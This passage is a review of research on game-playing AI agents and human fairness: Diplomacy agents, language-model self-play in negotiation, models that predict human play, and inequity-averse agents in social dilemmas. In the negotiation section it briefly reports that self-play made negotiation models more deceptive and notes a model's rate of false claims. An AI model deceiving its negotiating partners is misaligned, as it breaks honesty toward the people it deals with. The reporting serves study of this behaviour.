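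The six people in DORA's games must have averaged 14.5%, so DORA did about as well as its typical opponent. But Diplodocus-High scored about 14 points more against the same pool of players, so DORA's generalization gap was probably at least that large, although the standard error of this difference is about 5 points.

The tournament provides much weaker evidence for Diplodocus's way of using human data. Diplodocus led the best response to cloned humans by only 3 or 4 points, with a standard error of nearly 6, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that these results do not clearly separate the agents. In games among artificial agents, Diplodocus scored 28 to 29% and the best response to cloned humans scored 18%, with standard errors of 1 point. However, five of the eight baseline agents in that test used the same kind of search as Diplodocus, so the test may have favored agents that expect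 such partners.

A plausible reason for Diplodocus to do better is that it was built on the assumption that people usually avoid very bad moves. A clone sometimes blunders in ways that people wouldn't, and an agent that trains against clones learns to rely on these blunders.

### Conventions or fairness

Bakhtin and colleagues attribute the failure of self-play in Diplomacy to a policy that does not fit the norms and expectations of potential human allies. These norms could be conventions, such as who moves and who supports, or they could include fairness rules that people enforce even at a loss to themselves. An agent that breaks a convention loses reward because its moves don't fit with other players' moves, whereas one that breaks a fairness norm loses reward because someone chooses to punish it. DORA's failure with reruns of its own training supports the convention explanation but doesn't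 rule out some punishment by human players.

There is some evidence that they did. Bakhtin and colleagues asked three expert players to review seven games by each agent without knowing which agent was which. One wrote that DORA doesn't seem to "account for vindictiveness", and described a game in which DORA, playing Turkey, kept acting as if Russia wouldn't attack. Another complained that DORA attacked too many players at once without accounting for how this would turn them against it.

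The same experts thought DORA had problems besides other players' anger, including poor openings, weak defense and easily avoidable blunders. They disagreed about Diplodocus-Low, whose play one called exceptional and another called very weak.

Agents that train together can learn to expect retaliation that benefits the retaliator later by deterring further attacks, but they are less likely to expect retaliation that leaves the retaliator worse off. DORA's networks also receive only the current position, the previous one and recent orders, so they cannot account for an attack from several turns ago unless it has left traces on the board. A person may remember that attack until the end of the game.

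We cannot tell from Diplodocus's better results which problem mattered more, since records of human games contain both conventions and grudges. Diplodocus could even underestimate how often players retaliate when it lowers their own expected score. During play, it usually assigns equal probability to λ values of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 for each of the other players. In the earlier example, only players with λ = 0.1 would often strike back, so the predicted share would be about 19%, compared with the actual 90%. The error would be smaller if retaliation lowered a player's expected score by less. A direct test would take turns on which striking back lowers a player's expected score, and compare how often people do it with how often each agent predicts they will.

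Punishment can also be useful among agents that have no sense of fairness. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) let Diplomacy agents agree on contracts about their joint plans. These agents outperformed agents that could not negotiate, but were vulnerable to others that broke their agreements. When agents were inclined to punish those that broke contracts, the advantage of breaking them became much smaller.

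An agent that trained with partners like these could learn that breaking agreements lowers its reward, but it would learn only what these partners punish and how severely. The 16-city study showed that people also punish cooperators, and an agent whose partners punished only broken contracts would have no reason to expect that.

### Negotiating in words

Cicero, which Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues introduced in 2022, plays the full version of Diplomacy, in which players talk to each other before they write their orders. It uses piKL to predict what the other players will do, based on the board and their conversations, and then chooses its own orders. A language model trained on human games turns the plan into messages, and filters remove messages that are nonsensical or would harm Cicero's position. In 40 online games, Cicero's average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human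 opponents.

The opponents did not know they were playing with an agent, so this result shows how Cicero did with people who thought it was human. Its success may also owe more to tactics than to diplomacy. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) examined another two dozen games with people to assess how well Cicero communicates. According to Lee (2024), in *Deception, Persuasion, and AI*, negotiation and communication were not its strength. Cicero's designers say that it takes into account only how messages affect the current turn's actions, not how they affect relationships over the rest of the game. It therefore has no explicit way to weigh an immediate gain against a lasting grudge.

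Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) had earlier used self-play in a simpler negotiation. In their paper, *Deal or No Deal?*, two players divide books, hats and balls by chatting. Each player has a different, private set of values for the items, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The human data consist of 5,805 dialogues, according to *Rethinking Action Spaces for Reinforcement Learning in End-to-end Dialog Agents* (2019). Lewis and colleagues first trained small language models on these dialogues, then let them practice with each other. Self-play made the models more deceptive. It also gradually moved their language away from what people could understand, so the researchers alternated it with further training on human dialogues.

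In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the same game to train GPT-3.5, a much larger language model. In each of ten rounds, the model played 500 games against itself, and the researchers trained it further on the dialogues with above-average scores. They also varied the reward. Each player received their own points plus w times the other player's, where w was 0 in the original game, 1 when the game was fully cooperative and −1 when it was strictly competitive.

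| Average score | With itself, before | With itself, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game (w = 0) | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |
| Cooperative game (w = 1) | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |

(The "after" columns give the best results during training. Scores with people in the cooperative game began to fall before the tenth round.)

Self-play thus improved results with people in both games, even though theory offers no guarantee for either. Theory does offer a guarantee for the strictly competitive game, but self-play failed there. The trained models routinely failed to reach agreements with people and didn't improve against GPT-4 either. The guarantee applies to the point where a sound self-play algorithm converges, and training a model for ten rounds on its own better dialogues doesn't necessarily reach that point.

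GPT-3.5 may have avoided DORA's problem because it had already learned English, and presumably some ordinary bargaining habits, from a huge amount of human writing. Ten rounds may also have been too few for it to develop private conventions. In contrast to the 2017 result, the share of messages with false or contradictory claims fell from 27% to 6% in the original game.

The model's results with people improved almost entirely because it reached more agreements, not because it negotiated more shrewdly. Agreements rose from 13.3% to 76.5% of the original games as it learned to follow the rules and stopped inventing items. Once Liao and colleagues excluded games without an agreement, more training was no longer associated with higher scores against people (the correlation fell from 0.29 to −0.04). Training on 300 human games produced an average score of 4.8 against people, nearly as high as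 after all ten rounds of self-play. Adding two rounds of self-play raised it to 5.7.

After training, the model still reached agreement less often with people (76.5%) than with itself (96.4%). Some people failed to reach agreement because they didn't read its long messages to the end. Others may have refused splits they considered unfair. Participants earned 20 cents per point, so walking away from 2 points cost only 40 cents. The overall agreement rate doesn't show how much each of these contributed. If people were rejecting unfair splits, they should have walked away more often when the model offered them a smaller share, whereas misunderstandings should have been about as common at any share.

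## Predicting human play from data

Diplodocus relied on a partner model, which predicts how the other players will act. Most research on predicting human play uses much simpler games than Diplomacy.

### Noise and levels of reasoning

The simplest predictors start from a selfish player and add human limitations. In the quantal response model, which McKelvey and Palfrey published in 1995, people choose better options more often but not always. If u(a) is the expected utility of option a, the probability of choosing it is

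P(a) = exp(ρ × u(a)) / Σ exp(ρ × u(a′))

When the precision ρ is zero, people choose at random, and as it grows they approach a best response. (The formula that Jacob and colleagues use in piKL reduces to this one, with ρ = 1/λ, if the clone chooses every action equally often.)

A noisy but selfish responder in the ultimatum game accepts an offer of y with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−ρy)). This probability is above one half for any positive offer, so noise alone cannot explain why most people reject very low offers. The table compares two versions of the model with the invented acceptance curve from the first section. The selfish version has ρ = 0.61, which matches the curve at an offer of 4. The other version uses the Fehr–Schmidt utility function with α = 0.4 and ρ = 0.78, which matches the curve at offers of 3 to 5.

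| Offer, out of 10 | Acceptance curve | Noisy and selfish | Noisy and inequity-averse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 65% | 15% |
| 2 | 50% | 77% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 86% | 75% |
| 4 | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| 5 | 98% | 95% | 98% |

An agent that relied on the selfish version would offer 2, expecting to earn 6.18, but would earn only 4. An agent that relied on the inequity-averse version would offer 4, which is the best offer.

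Level-k models limit how far people think ahead. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player responds to level 0, a level-2 player responds to level 1, and so on. Hartford, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Deep Learning for Predicting Human Strategic Behavior*, give an example of a game in which both players choose one of three options at the same time. Both face these payoffs:

| Your option | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C | Average |
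|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 18 | 10.3 |
| B | 5 | 20 | 0 | 8.3 |
| C | 8 | 25 | 15 | 16.0 |

A level-1 player chooses C because it has the highest average payoff. A level-2 player expects C and chooses A. Players at higher levels also choose A, which is the Nash equilibrium, although both players would earn twice as much if they chose B.

The predictions depend heavily on what level-0 players do. If level-0 responders in the ultimatum game toss a coin to decide whether to accept each offer, a selfish level-1 proposer offers the minimum. If they instead pick their lowest acceptable offer at random from 1 to 10, they accept an offer of y with probability y/10, and the level-1 proposer offers half. A level-2 proposer offers the minimum either way, because a selfish level-1 responder accepts anything.

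### Neural networks for matrix games

Hartford and colleagues trained a neural network on choices from nine experiments with matrix games, in which two players each choose once, at the same time, from a table of payoffs. The network takes the table as input and predicts what share of people will choose each option. An ordinary network often learned quirks of the training data that did not carry over to the test data. The researchers therefore designed theirs to handle tables of any size and to make the same predictions whatever order the options were listed in.

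The best earlier model combined quantal response, several levels of reasoning and hand-made rules for level-0 players. The network predicted the test data significantly better, a considerably larger improvement than those rules had brought. Surprisingly, the best version of the network had no separate layers for reasoning about the other player.

d'Eon, Murad and colleagues (2025), in *ElementaryNet*, found a likely reason. They proved that the layers meant to represent level-0 behavior could also represent a response to the other player's likely choice. They then built a network that cannot do this, because it first reduces the two payoffs in each cell to a single number, such as their sum or difference. By itself, this network predicted people worse than a model with two parameters. But once d'Eon and colleagues added players who respond to its predictions, it did about as well as the 2016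 design.

Their data cover 366 games and 26,553 choices, but the results depended so much on which games were in the test set that they repeated the whole procedure 250 times. They also tried many simple models with two hand-made rules for level-0 players. The best included a fairness rule, which favors options that could lead to the smallest payoff gap. Concern for equality thus seems to help predict choices even when players can't punish each other.

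Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected far more data. They generated 2,416 games with two options per player, counting each side of a game separately. 4,673 Americans each played 20 of these games without feedback. The researchers measured each model's completeness, which is 0% for random guessing and 100% for a neural network trained on the same data.

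| Model | Completeness |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level 1 with noise and risk aversion | 82% |
| Best model with the same parameters in every game | 86.5% |
| Model in which neural networks set the parameters for each game | 97% |
| Neural network alone | 100% by definition |

The neural network is a demanding benchmark. Its mean squared error was 0.0073, and even perfect predictions would have an error of about 0.004 because of chance differences among the roughly 39 people who played each game. The results were similar on 500 new games with new participants, where the model in the fourth row explained 91% of the variation, compared with 89% in the original test. However, the same procedure generated the new games, so this does not show how the model would do with a different kind of game.

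Zhu and colleagues conclude that people choose less consistently in complex games. But their structural models have no term for the other player's payoff, so a choice made out of fairness can be counted as noise. The feature with the largest weight in predicting noise was how far a player's highest possible payoff exceeded the other player's. Some of this apparent noise may therefore come from people who give up money because they are ahead.

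None of these matrix-game studies tests how people react to an offer or to free riding, because the players choose simultaneously and only once. High accuracy in these games is therefore weak evidence that a model can predict rejections or punishment.

### Centaur

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) tried to build one model that could predict human choices in many kinds of experiments. They started from Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta, and trained additional parameters equal to 0.15% of the original number. The training data, called Psych-101, describe 160 experiments in ordinary language and contain more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people.

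On participants it had not seen, Centaur's average loss was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for models psychologists had designed for particular tasks. This is roughly equivalent to giving a person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 56% and 57%. Centaur also did better than both when Binz and colleagues changed the story around a familiar task or added a third option to a gambling task. It did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which was absent from the training data.

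Economic games were also absent from the training data. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur still predicted choices in such games well, while smaller models and language models without the extra training did so less consistently. This result is encouraging, but they do not show that Centaur can predict who rejects which offer or who punishes a cooperator. They plan to add economic games to the data and acknowledge that most of their participants came from WEIRD populations.

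In another test, Centaur took the place of human participants and predicted another player's moves in four well-known economic games. It was right 64% of the time when that player was a person, but only 35% when the player was an artificial agent with matched statistics. Human participants showed a similar pattern. An agent that relied on Centaur could therefore misjudge artificial partners, whereas the usual problem with self-play is that agents misjudge human ones.

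Much of Centaur's advantage may come from seeing a person's earlier choices. In two experiments, Binz and colleagues had it predict each choice without this history, and it did only about as well as the specialized models. An agent that makes a single offer to a stranger has no such history, so it may gain little from Centaur.

Critics object mainly to the claim that Centaur is a model of human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is at most a step toward a model of behavior without cognition, because it specifies no mental mechanisms and could probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system can match human answers without reaching them the way humans do.

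A partner model does not have to think like a person to predict accurately, but if it doesn't, its predictions may fail when the situation changes. Suppose the training data contain only ultimatum games in which proposers could offer any split. One predictor might learn that people reject an offer of 2 units out of 10, and another that they reject it when the proposer could have offered more. Both would fit the data equally well, but only the second would predict fewer rejections when the proposer had no better option.

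### Simulated participants

Researchers also use general-purpose language models to simulate human participants. Sreedhar and Chilton (2024), in *Simulating Strategic Reasoning*, did this with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a five-round ultimatum game. They told the models whether each player was greedy or fair, and asked for a strategy before play began. In one setup, a single model wrote both players' moves. In the other, each player was a separate agent that could not see the other's personality.

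Across 40 simulations, separate agents played consistently with human behavior 87.5% of the time, compared with 50% for a single model. Most of the single model's failures came from strategies that were incomplete or did not fit the assigned personality.

These percentages measure how well the models act out described personalities, not how well they predict actual people. Sreedhar and Chilton drew up ranges of acceptable behavior from earlier studies and checked whether the simulated players stayed within them. A fair responder, for example, had to accept first offers of 40 cents or more out of a dollar and reject anything lower. To predict an acceptance curve, one would also need to know how common each personality is.

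Sreedhar and Chilton also describe a 2023 study by Aher and colleagues that comes closer to testing an acceptance curve. It compared a language model's simulated ultimatum responses with four results from human experiments. Three lay on the model's curve and the fourth was less than 10% away. But the ultimatum game is so well known that the model's training data probably included its results. A less familiar game would better test whether the model can predict people's choices. The study also doesn't show what language models choose when they play for themselves.

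### Accurate predictions and bad decisions

Even a predictor that is accurate on average can lead an agent to make a bad offer. Suppose an agent learns the invented acceptance curve from records of human play. It has seen enough offers of 3, 4 and 5 to know their acceptance rates almost exactly, but only four offers of 2, which people accept half the time. The chance that at least three of those four were accepted is

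(4 + 1) / 2⁴ = 5/16

In that case, the agent estimates an acceptance rate of 75% or 100%, so it expects an offer of 2 to earn 6 or 8. It therefore offers 2, which earns 4 on average, while an offer of 4 would earn 5.52.

Underestimates do no harm here. If people accepted none or only one of the four offers, the agent underestimates the acceptance rate but still correctly offers 4. Because an agent picks whichever offer looks best, it tends to pick offers whose acceptance rates it has overestimated. A single recorded offer of 1 can mislead the agent even more. There is a 10% chance that the responder accepted it, in which case the agent would expect to earn 9 by offering 1 but would actually earn 0.90 on average.

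A standard accuracy score would hardly reveal the problem. If 4 of 400 recorded offers were offers of 2, an error of 25 percentage points on them would add only about 0.0006 to the mean squared error, less than a tenth of the total error of Zhu and colleagues' neural network. Measuring how much an agent earns by acting on the predictions would be more informative. *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* (2019) reports both the accuracy and the economic value of predictions. In its 12 games, neural networks beat older models of learning on both measures.

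### Better estimates for rare offers

One remedy is to take uncertainty into account. If the agent initially considers every acceptance rate equally likely, its estimate after seeing a acceptances in n offers is (a + 1) / (n + 2). Three acceptances out of four then give an estimate of 67% and an expected return of 5.33, so the agent correctly offers 4. It makes the mistake only if all four offers were accepted, which reduces the probability of the mistake from 5/16 to 1/16. But this adjustment isn't enough if the agent has seen only one offer of 1 and it was accepted, because the estimate is again 67% and the agent expects to earn 6 by offering 1.

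A structured model can also use what the agent knows about other offers. If it assumed only that higher offers are never less acceptable, its estimate for an offer of 2 would be at most 75%, the rate for an offer of 3, which is still high enough to mislead the agent. The noisy inequity-averse model works better. When fitted only to offers of 3 to 5, it predicts that 42% of people would accept an offer of 2 and 15% would accept an offer of 1, so the agent offers 4.

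However, the structure has to suit the people whose play it predicts, and this one would not suit the Sursurunga, who often reject very generous offers. Results from d'Eon and colleagues suggest that a well-chosen structure need not reduce accuracy, at least in matrix games.

The agent could instead collect more data by deliberately making rare offers. Each additional offer of 2 costs it 1.52 on average. With 16 more, it would have 20, and the chance of wrongly preferring an offer of 2 would fall from 31% to about 6%. The experiment would cost about 24 units and save about 0.39 per later game, so it would recover its cost after a little over 60 games. The agent would also make unfair offers to 16 people, about half of whom would leave with nothing.

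Researchers can oversample rare cases before an agent plays anyone. In 87.5% of the types of games that Zhu and colleagues generated, at least one player had an option that was always best, so they included more examples of each of the other types. In the ultimatum game, researchers can ask responders in advance which offers they would accept, as in the second round of experiments in small-scale societies. This gives them an answer for every offer, including rare ones.

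### When people react to the agent

All these remedies assume that people will keep behaving as they did in the data, but an agent can change that behavior by acting on its predictions. Suppose it plays ten rounds with the same person, starts by offering 3 out of 10, and raises its offer by 1 after each rejection until it reaches 5. A person who accepts every offer earns 30. Someone who notices the pattern can reject the first two offers and accept 5 in the remaining eight rounds, earning 40. The agent then earns 40 instead of 70.

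Data from people who met each proposer only once would not prepare the agent for people who reject an offer to get a better one later. More data of the same kind would not help, because people in one-time games have no reason to do this. People may also reject more low offers when they know they are training an AI, as Treiman and colleagues found.

A partner model therefore needs to predict how people respond to the agent's overall strategy as well as its current offer. The networks in *Neural Networks for Predicting Human Interactions in Repeated Games* partly do this by predicting each move from the players' past moves, without using the payoffs. They outperformed the other models even in games they had not seen. But they can learn only reactions that appear in their data, so a designer who wants to know how people respond to a particular agent has to record people playing with it, and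 collect new data whenever its policy changes substantially.

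## Agents built to be inequity-averse

A designer can give an agent a fairness motive of its own instead of predicting how people react to unfairness. The usual method is to reduce the agent's reward whenever payoffs are unequal. Most researchers who have tried this wanted artificial agents to cooperate with each other, and only one of the studies below had people play with the agents.

### Learning what to offer

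de Jong, Tuyls and Verbeeck (2008), in *Artificial agents learning human fairness*, gave the Fehr–Schmidt utility function to agents that played the ultimatum game over 100 units. The proposer learned by trial and error. In each round it compared its current demand with a random variation and moved toward whichever brought more utility. The responder did not learn. It simply rejected any split that gave it negative utility, which for α = 0.6 means any offer below 27.3.

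The proposer learned roughly what the formula predicts. With β = 0.3, it offered 27.7 on average, and it kept everything if the responder had no veto. With β = 0.7, it offered half even without a veto. Learning was harder in games with more learners, because utility rises as an agent demands more and then drops to zero as soon as someone rejects. This drop could throw the learning rule far off course, so de Jong and colleagues capped how much a demand could change in one step. With that cap, the first two agents in a three-player version took 41 each and left 18 for the third, which would have accepted as little as 15.8.

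de Jong and colleagues conclude that their agents play in a human way, but human proposers offer about 40%. On the acceptance curve implied by Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution, 60% of people would accept an offer of 27.7. The agent would therefore earn about 43 per game with people, while an offer of a third would earn 60, so its generalization gap is about 17.

The agent offers too little mainly because its training partners were all alike. If the same proposer (β = 0.3) faced Fehr and Schmidt's mix of responders, its best offer would be 44, much closer to what people offer. In this case, giving each agent its own α and β changes the results more than the fairness motive does, although de Jong and colleagues expected it to make little difference.

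### Cleanup and Harvest

In the ultimatum game, a player receives the whole payoff at once. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) extended the model to games that unfold over time. Five agents move around a grid for 1,000 steps, see only the area around them, and earn a reward of 1 for each apple they collect.

- In Cleanup, waste builds up in a body of water that feeds an apple field. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow, and the game starts with so much that none grow at all. Cleaning earns nothing and takes an agent away from the field, so each agent does best if the others clean.
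- In Harvest, apples grow back faster when there are more apples nearby, and an area that agents have picked bare never recovers. Each agent is tempted to pick quickly, but the group collects more over the whole game if everyone holds back.

In both games, an agent can also pay 1 to fine another agent 50. Reward maximizers failed to cooperate in either game.

Apples arrive at different times, so comparing rewards at a single step would make whoever had just picked an apple look rich. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each player j a reward trace eⱼ, a running total in which older rewards gradually fade:

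eⱼ(now) = γλ × eⱼ(one step ago) + rⱼ(now)

Here rⱼ is the reward from the game, γ is the discount factor and λ is a second number that sets how quickly rewards fade. With N players, agent i then learns from the subjective reward

uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − eᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(eᵢ − eⱼ, 0)

where both sums run over the other players. (The published formula has the index j on both traces in the β term, which would compare each player with itself and always give zero. The one-round formula in the same paper has i minus j, so this is almost certainly a misprint.)

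Hughes and colleagues compare the two penalties to envy and guilt, and mostly tested them separately. An envy-like agent loses reward when it earns less than others (α), and a guilt-like agent loses reward when it earns more (β). The best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05.

### Why these are not human values of α and β

A β of 0.05 looks small next to the average of 0.315 in Fehr and Schmidt's original distribution. But the traces add up past rewards, so they magnify differences. If one agent earns d more than another at every step, the gap between their traces grows toward

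d × (1 + γλ + (γλ)² + …) = d / (1 − γλ)

Hughes and colleagues do not report γ or λ. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2018) used the same kind of trace with 0.975 in place of γλ, which multiplies a steady difference by 40. With that value, a β of 0.05 works like a β of 2 in a one-round game, and an α of 5 works like an α of 200.

If a guilt-like agent that is ahead of everyone picks one more apple, it earns 1 but loses 0.05 at that step, slightly less at the next, and so on. The losses total 2, or about 1.4 if the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step, so it would do better to leave the apple alone. Whenever γλ is above 0.95, a β of 0.05 works like a β above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for people.

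So much guilt may be necessary in these games. Hughes and colleagues make a theoretical argument that one can adapt to a group of five. Suppose that in the short run a defector earns d and a cooperator earns only c, because the benefits of cooperation come later. If x of the other four cooperate, a guilt-like defector gets

d − β × (d − c) × x/4

This is less than c only if βx/4 is above 1, which requires β to be above 1. With β = 2, an agent prefers to cooperate if at least three of the other four do. A patient agent that could foresee the apples its cleaning would produce might need less guilt to cooperate.

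### Guilt in Cleanup, fines in Harvest

In Cleanup, groups of five guilt-like agents did well, with two of them consistently removing large amounts of waste. Cleaning is the quickest way for an agent to reduce its guilt penalty, since it creates apples for the others. Envy-like agents did not cooperate any better than reward maximizers. They can fine players who don't clean, but those players don't learn from the fine that cleaning is worthwhile.

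In Harvest, by contrast, guilt helped only a little, even when all five agents had it, probably because an agent's lead depends heavily on where the apples happen to be. Envy helped much more. A single envy-like agent was enough to keep the other four from exhausting the apples, because it fined them when they took too much.

Hughes and colleagues also delayed the guilt and envy penalties, and the benefit disappeared. This suggests the penalties work because they come soon after the harmful action. An agent that strips an area bare will earn less, but that loss comes later and is hard to learn about through trial and error, whereas a guilt penalty or a fine arrives almost immediately.

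Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that guilt-like agents are easy to exploit, and cooperation in Cleanup required a group made up of them. People could exploit a guilt-like agent by leaving the cleaning to it. In the trust game, most Americans who faced a cooperative machine took the money for themselves.

Hughes and colleagues also built three small games that resemble dictator experiments. Two agents collect apples in separate rooms, and one can press a button that changes how many apples the other can get. Reward maximizers had no reason to press it. Guilt-like agents often gave their own remaining apples to the other agent, and envy-like agents often removed a richer agent's apples, though this gained them no apples.

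### The price of a fine

A fine in these games takes 50 times as much from the target as the punisher gives up, compared with 3 times in the 16-city study. A single fine would also take more than half of an average agent's earnings in Wang and colleagues' version of Harvest, where five reward maximizers collect about 400 apples in total, or 80 each.

This low price may explain why one envy-like agent can control four others. Suppose all four are ahead of it, and it fines the one furthest ahead. Counted as a single round, its gap to the target shrinks by 49 and its gap to each of the other three grows by 1, so its utility changes by

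−1 + (α/4) × (49 − 3) = 11.5α − 1

Fining is worthwhile for any α above about 0.09. At the human price, the gap to the target shrinks by only 2, so the change is

−1 + (α/4) × (2 − 3) = −1 − α/4

This is negative for every α, so at that price an envy-like agent acting alone would have no reason to fine anyone unless it expected the fine to change what happened later. The Harvest result is therefore weak evidence that one inequity-averse person could sustain cooperation in a laboratory game, or that one such agent could do so among people.

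Fines also destroy much of the reward they protect. Each fine takes 51 from the group's total, compared with 4 for a punishment point in the 16-city study. Eight fines would therefore wipe out the 400 apples that reward maximizers collect. Hughes and colleagues call the cooperation in Harvest grossly inefficient and compare this inefficiency to the losses from punishment in human experiments.

### Other ways to build in a motive

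Wang and colleagues evolved the agents' motives instead of designing them by hand. Each agent had a small neural network that turned all the agents' reward traces into an extra reward. Agents learned how to play within their lifetimes, while the reward networks changed more slowly through mutation and selection.

When each agent had its own network and was matched with others at random, the networks evolved to be selfish, and the agents did no better in Cleanup than agents without them. Performance improved greatly when cooperative agents played mostly with each other. It also improved when all five players shared one network and selection favored networks that raised the group's total. Those agents did about as well as the hand-designed inequity-averse ones. But Wang and colleagues interpret the network that evolved in Cleanup as rewarding an agent when others got apples. That is closer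 to altruism than to inequity aversion, so a motive that helps artificial groups succeed may not resemble the one Fehr and Schmidt attribute to people.

McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, used social value orientation, a measure from psychology of how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. They expressed it as an angle. An agent at 0° wants rewards only for itself, one at 45° wants to earn the same as the others' average, and one at 90° wants all rewards to go to others. The agent loses reward in proportion to the difference between its preferred angle and

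actual angle = arctan(others' average reward / own reward)

Agents came from populations of 30 and played in groups of five. HarvestPatch is a variant of Harvest where apples grow in separate patches. An equality score of 1 means all agents earned the same amount.

| Population | HarvestPatch, total return | HarvestPatch, equality | Cleanup, total return | Cleanup, equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
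| All at 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All at 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All at 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

Agents built to equalize rewards (those at 45°) earned almost nothing in Cleanup. Uniformly altruistic populations earned more but shared it very unequally, because most agents worked for others while a few specialized in collecting the apples. Mixed populations with a high average angle avoided this inequality and did best in Cleanup. However, McKee and colleagues chose the penalty weight by testing populations of pure altruists, so the 45° agents might have done better with a different weight.

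Mixed populations may also be useful as training partners. In *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023) trained agents to play a best response to partners with varied orientations. In some situations, these agents coped better with new partners, which the researchers attribute to policies that depend on the partner. Training with varied partners addresses the generalization gap more directly than a fairness motive does.

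Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined altruism with fairness in one formula. For two players, an agent's utility is

u = [s × ownᵖ + (1 − s) × otherᵖ]^(1/p)

where "own" and "other" are the two players' expected future rewards and s is the weight on the agent's own. If p is 1, this is just a weighted sum. Lower values of p penalize inequality. With s = 0.3 and p = 0.2, which Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, dividing ten apples equally gives a utility of 5. If the partner gets all ten, utility is about 1.7, and if the agent gets all ten, it is only 0.02.

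In a two-player version of Cleanup where half of all attempts to clean failed, both agents learned to clean in 9 of 10 training runs, compared with 2 of 10 for agents modeled on those of Hughes and colleagues. But Wei and colleagues list as a limitation that their agents tend not to punish free riders. This is unsurprising, because utility in their formula rises with both players' rewards, and a fine lowers both. Such an agent would fine its partner only if it expected the fine to raise later rewards by enough to make up for the loss.

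### Playing with people

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022), 501 people played the game Coins with artificial agents. Two players of different colors collect colored coins, and in the basic version each coin earns its collector 1 point. If a player takes a coin of the other player's color, the other player loses 2 points, so both do best if they each take only their own color.

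Half of the agents had an orientation of 0° and learned to take every coin. The others had an orientation of 45° and learned to leave most of their partner's coins alone. Some agents of each kind replaced half of their moves with random ones, which made them look less competent.

People rated the 45° agents as much warmer and preferred them as partners. Among the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy ones, which presumably took fewer of their coins. In the last of three experiments, 301 people played one round with a single agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their ratings of the agent's warmth predicted this choice better than their own scores did.

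Participants did not always reciprocate the agents' restraint. Some wrote that they had taken coins from the 45° agents because it was easy, and that they felt bad about it. Selfish agents made other participants angry, and one reported "anger and hatred" toward an agent. Coins has no veto or fines, so angry participants could do little except take coins in return or refuse another round.

The study therefore shows that building a motive into an agent can make people more willing to keep playing with it. This matters for a reward maximizer if it loses future reward when people leave. The study does not show how these agents would fare against rejection or punishment. Its agents also used social value orientation rather than the inequity-averse reward of Hughes and colleagues. The other studies above used only artificial partners.

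### Comparing the agents with human behavior

The clearest success of these agents is that they reject low offers. De Jong and colleagues programmed their responder to do this, but it has one fixed threshold, whereas people's thresholds vary. Hughes and colleagues did not test the ultimatum game, but their formula implies much stricter responders. Suppose both players receive their shares in one step, nothing happens afterwards, and the traces again multiply differences by 40. An envy-like agent then rejects any offer below 49.9%, and a guilt-like agent rejects any offer above two-thirds.

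Agents with a social value orientation would reject fewer low offers as the stakes rose, because their penalty depends on the ratio of the rewards, not their size. An agent whose penalty for an 8/2 split is just large enough to make it reject 2 units out of 10 would accept 20 out of 100. People do not seem to behave this way, since human proposers offer nearly the same share whatever the sum. Wei and colleagues' agents would accept any positive offer in a single round, because even a very unequal split gives them more utility than getting nothing.

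None of the formulas includes intentions. An envy-like agent loses the same amount of reward whether another player gets a new apple by standing near it by chance or takes one that the group should have left to grow. A responder with any of these motives would treat an offer of 2 out of 10 the same way whether or not the proposer could have offered more. In a long game, an agent might learn to fine only deliberate greed, because fining someone for good luck doesn't change their behavior, but the studies did not test this. The formulas also leave out how rich the players were beforehand, although de Jong and colleagues report from earlier experiments that people accept less from a poor proposer than from a rich one.

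These studies did not test excuses either. The agents had nothing to gain by avoiding information, because the designers calculated the penalties from everyone's actual rewards. If the penalties depended only on the rewards an agent had seen, the agent could avoid them by not looking at what others received. It might then learn something like willful ignorance, even though it had no image to protect.

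Antisocial punishment does not follow from any of these motives, and inequity aversion usually discourages it. An agent that wanted to be ahead might punish cooperators. McKee and colleagues note that other orientations exist but tested only those from 0° to 90°. Their selfish agents fined each other constantly at the start of training, when their actions were close to random, and then learned to stop. Some envy-like agents may fine cooperators who happen to be ahead. Hughes and colleagues expect agents to fine mainly defectors, but they assume this in their theoretical argument and do not prove it. An agent trained with such partners would have little reason to expect the punishment that contributors received in Muscat or Athens.

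Designers could reproduce some cultural differences by changing α. An α of about 0.08 would match the average Tsimane responder, and an α of about 1.6 would match the average Gusii responder. The studies above did not fit their agents to any particular society.

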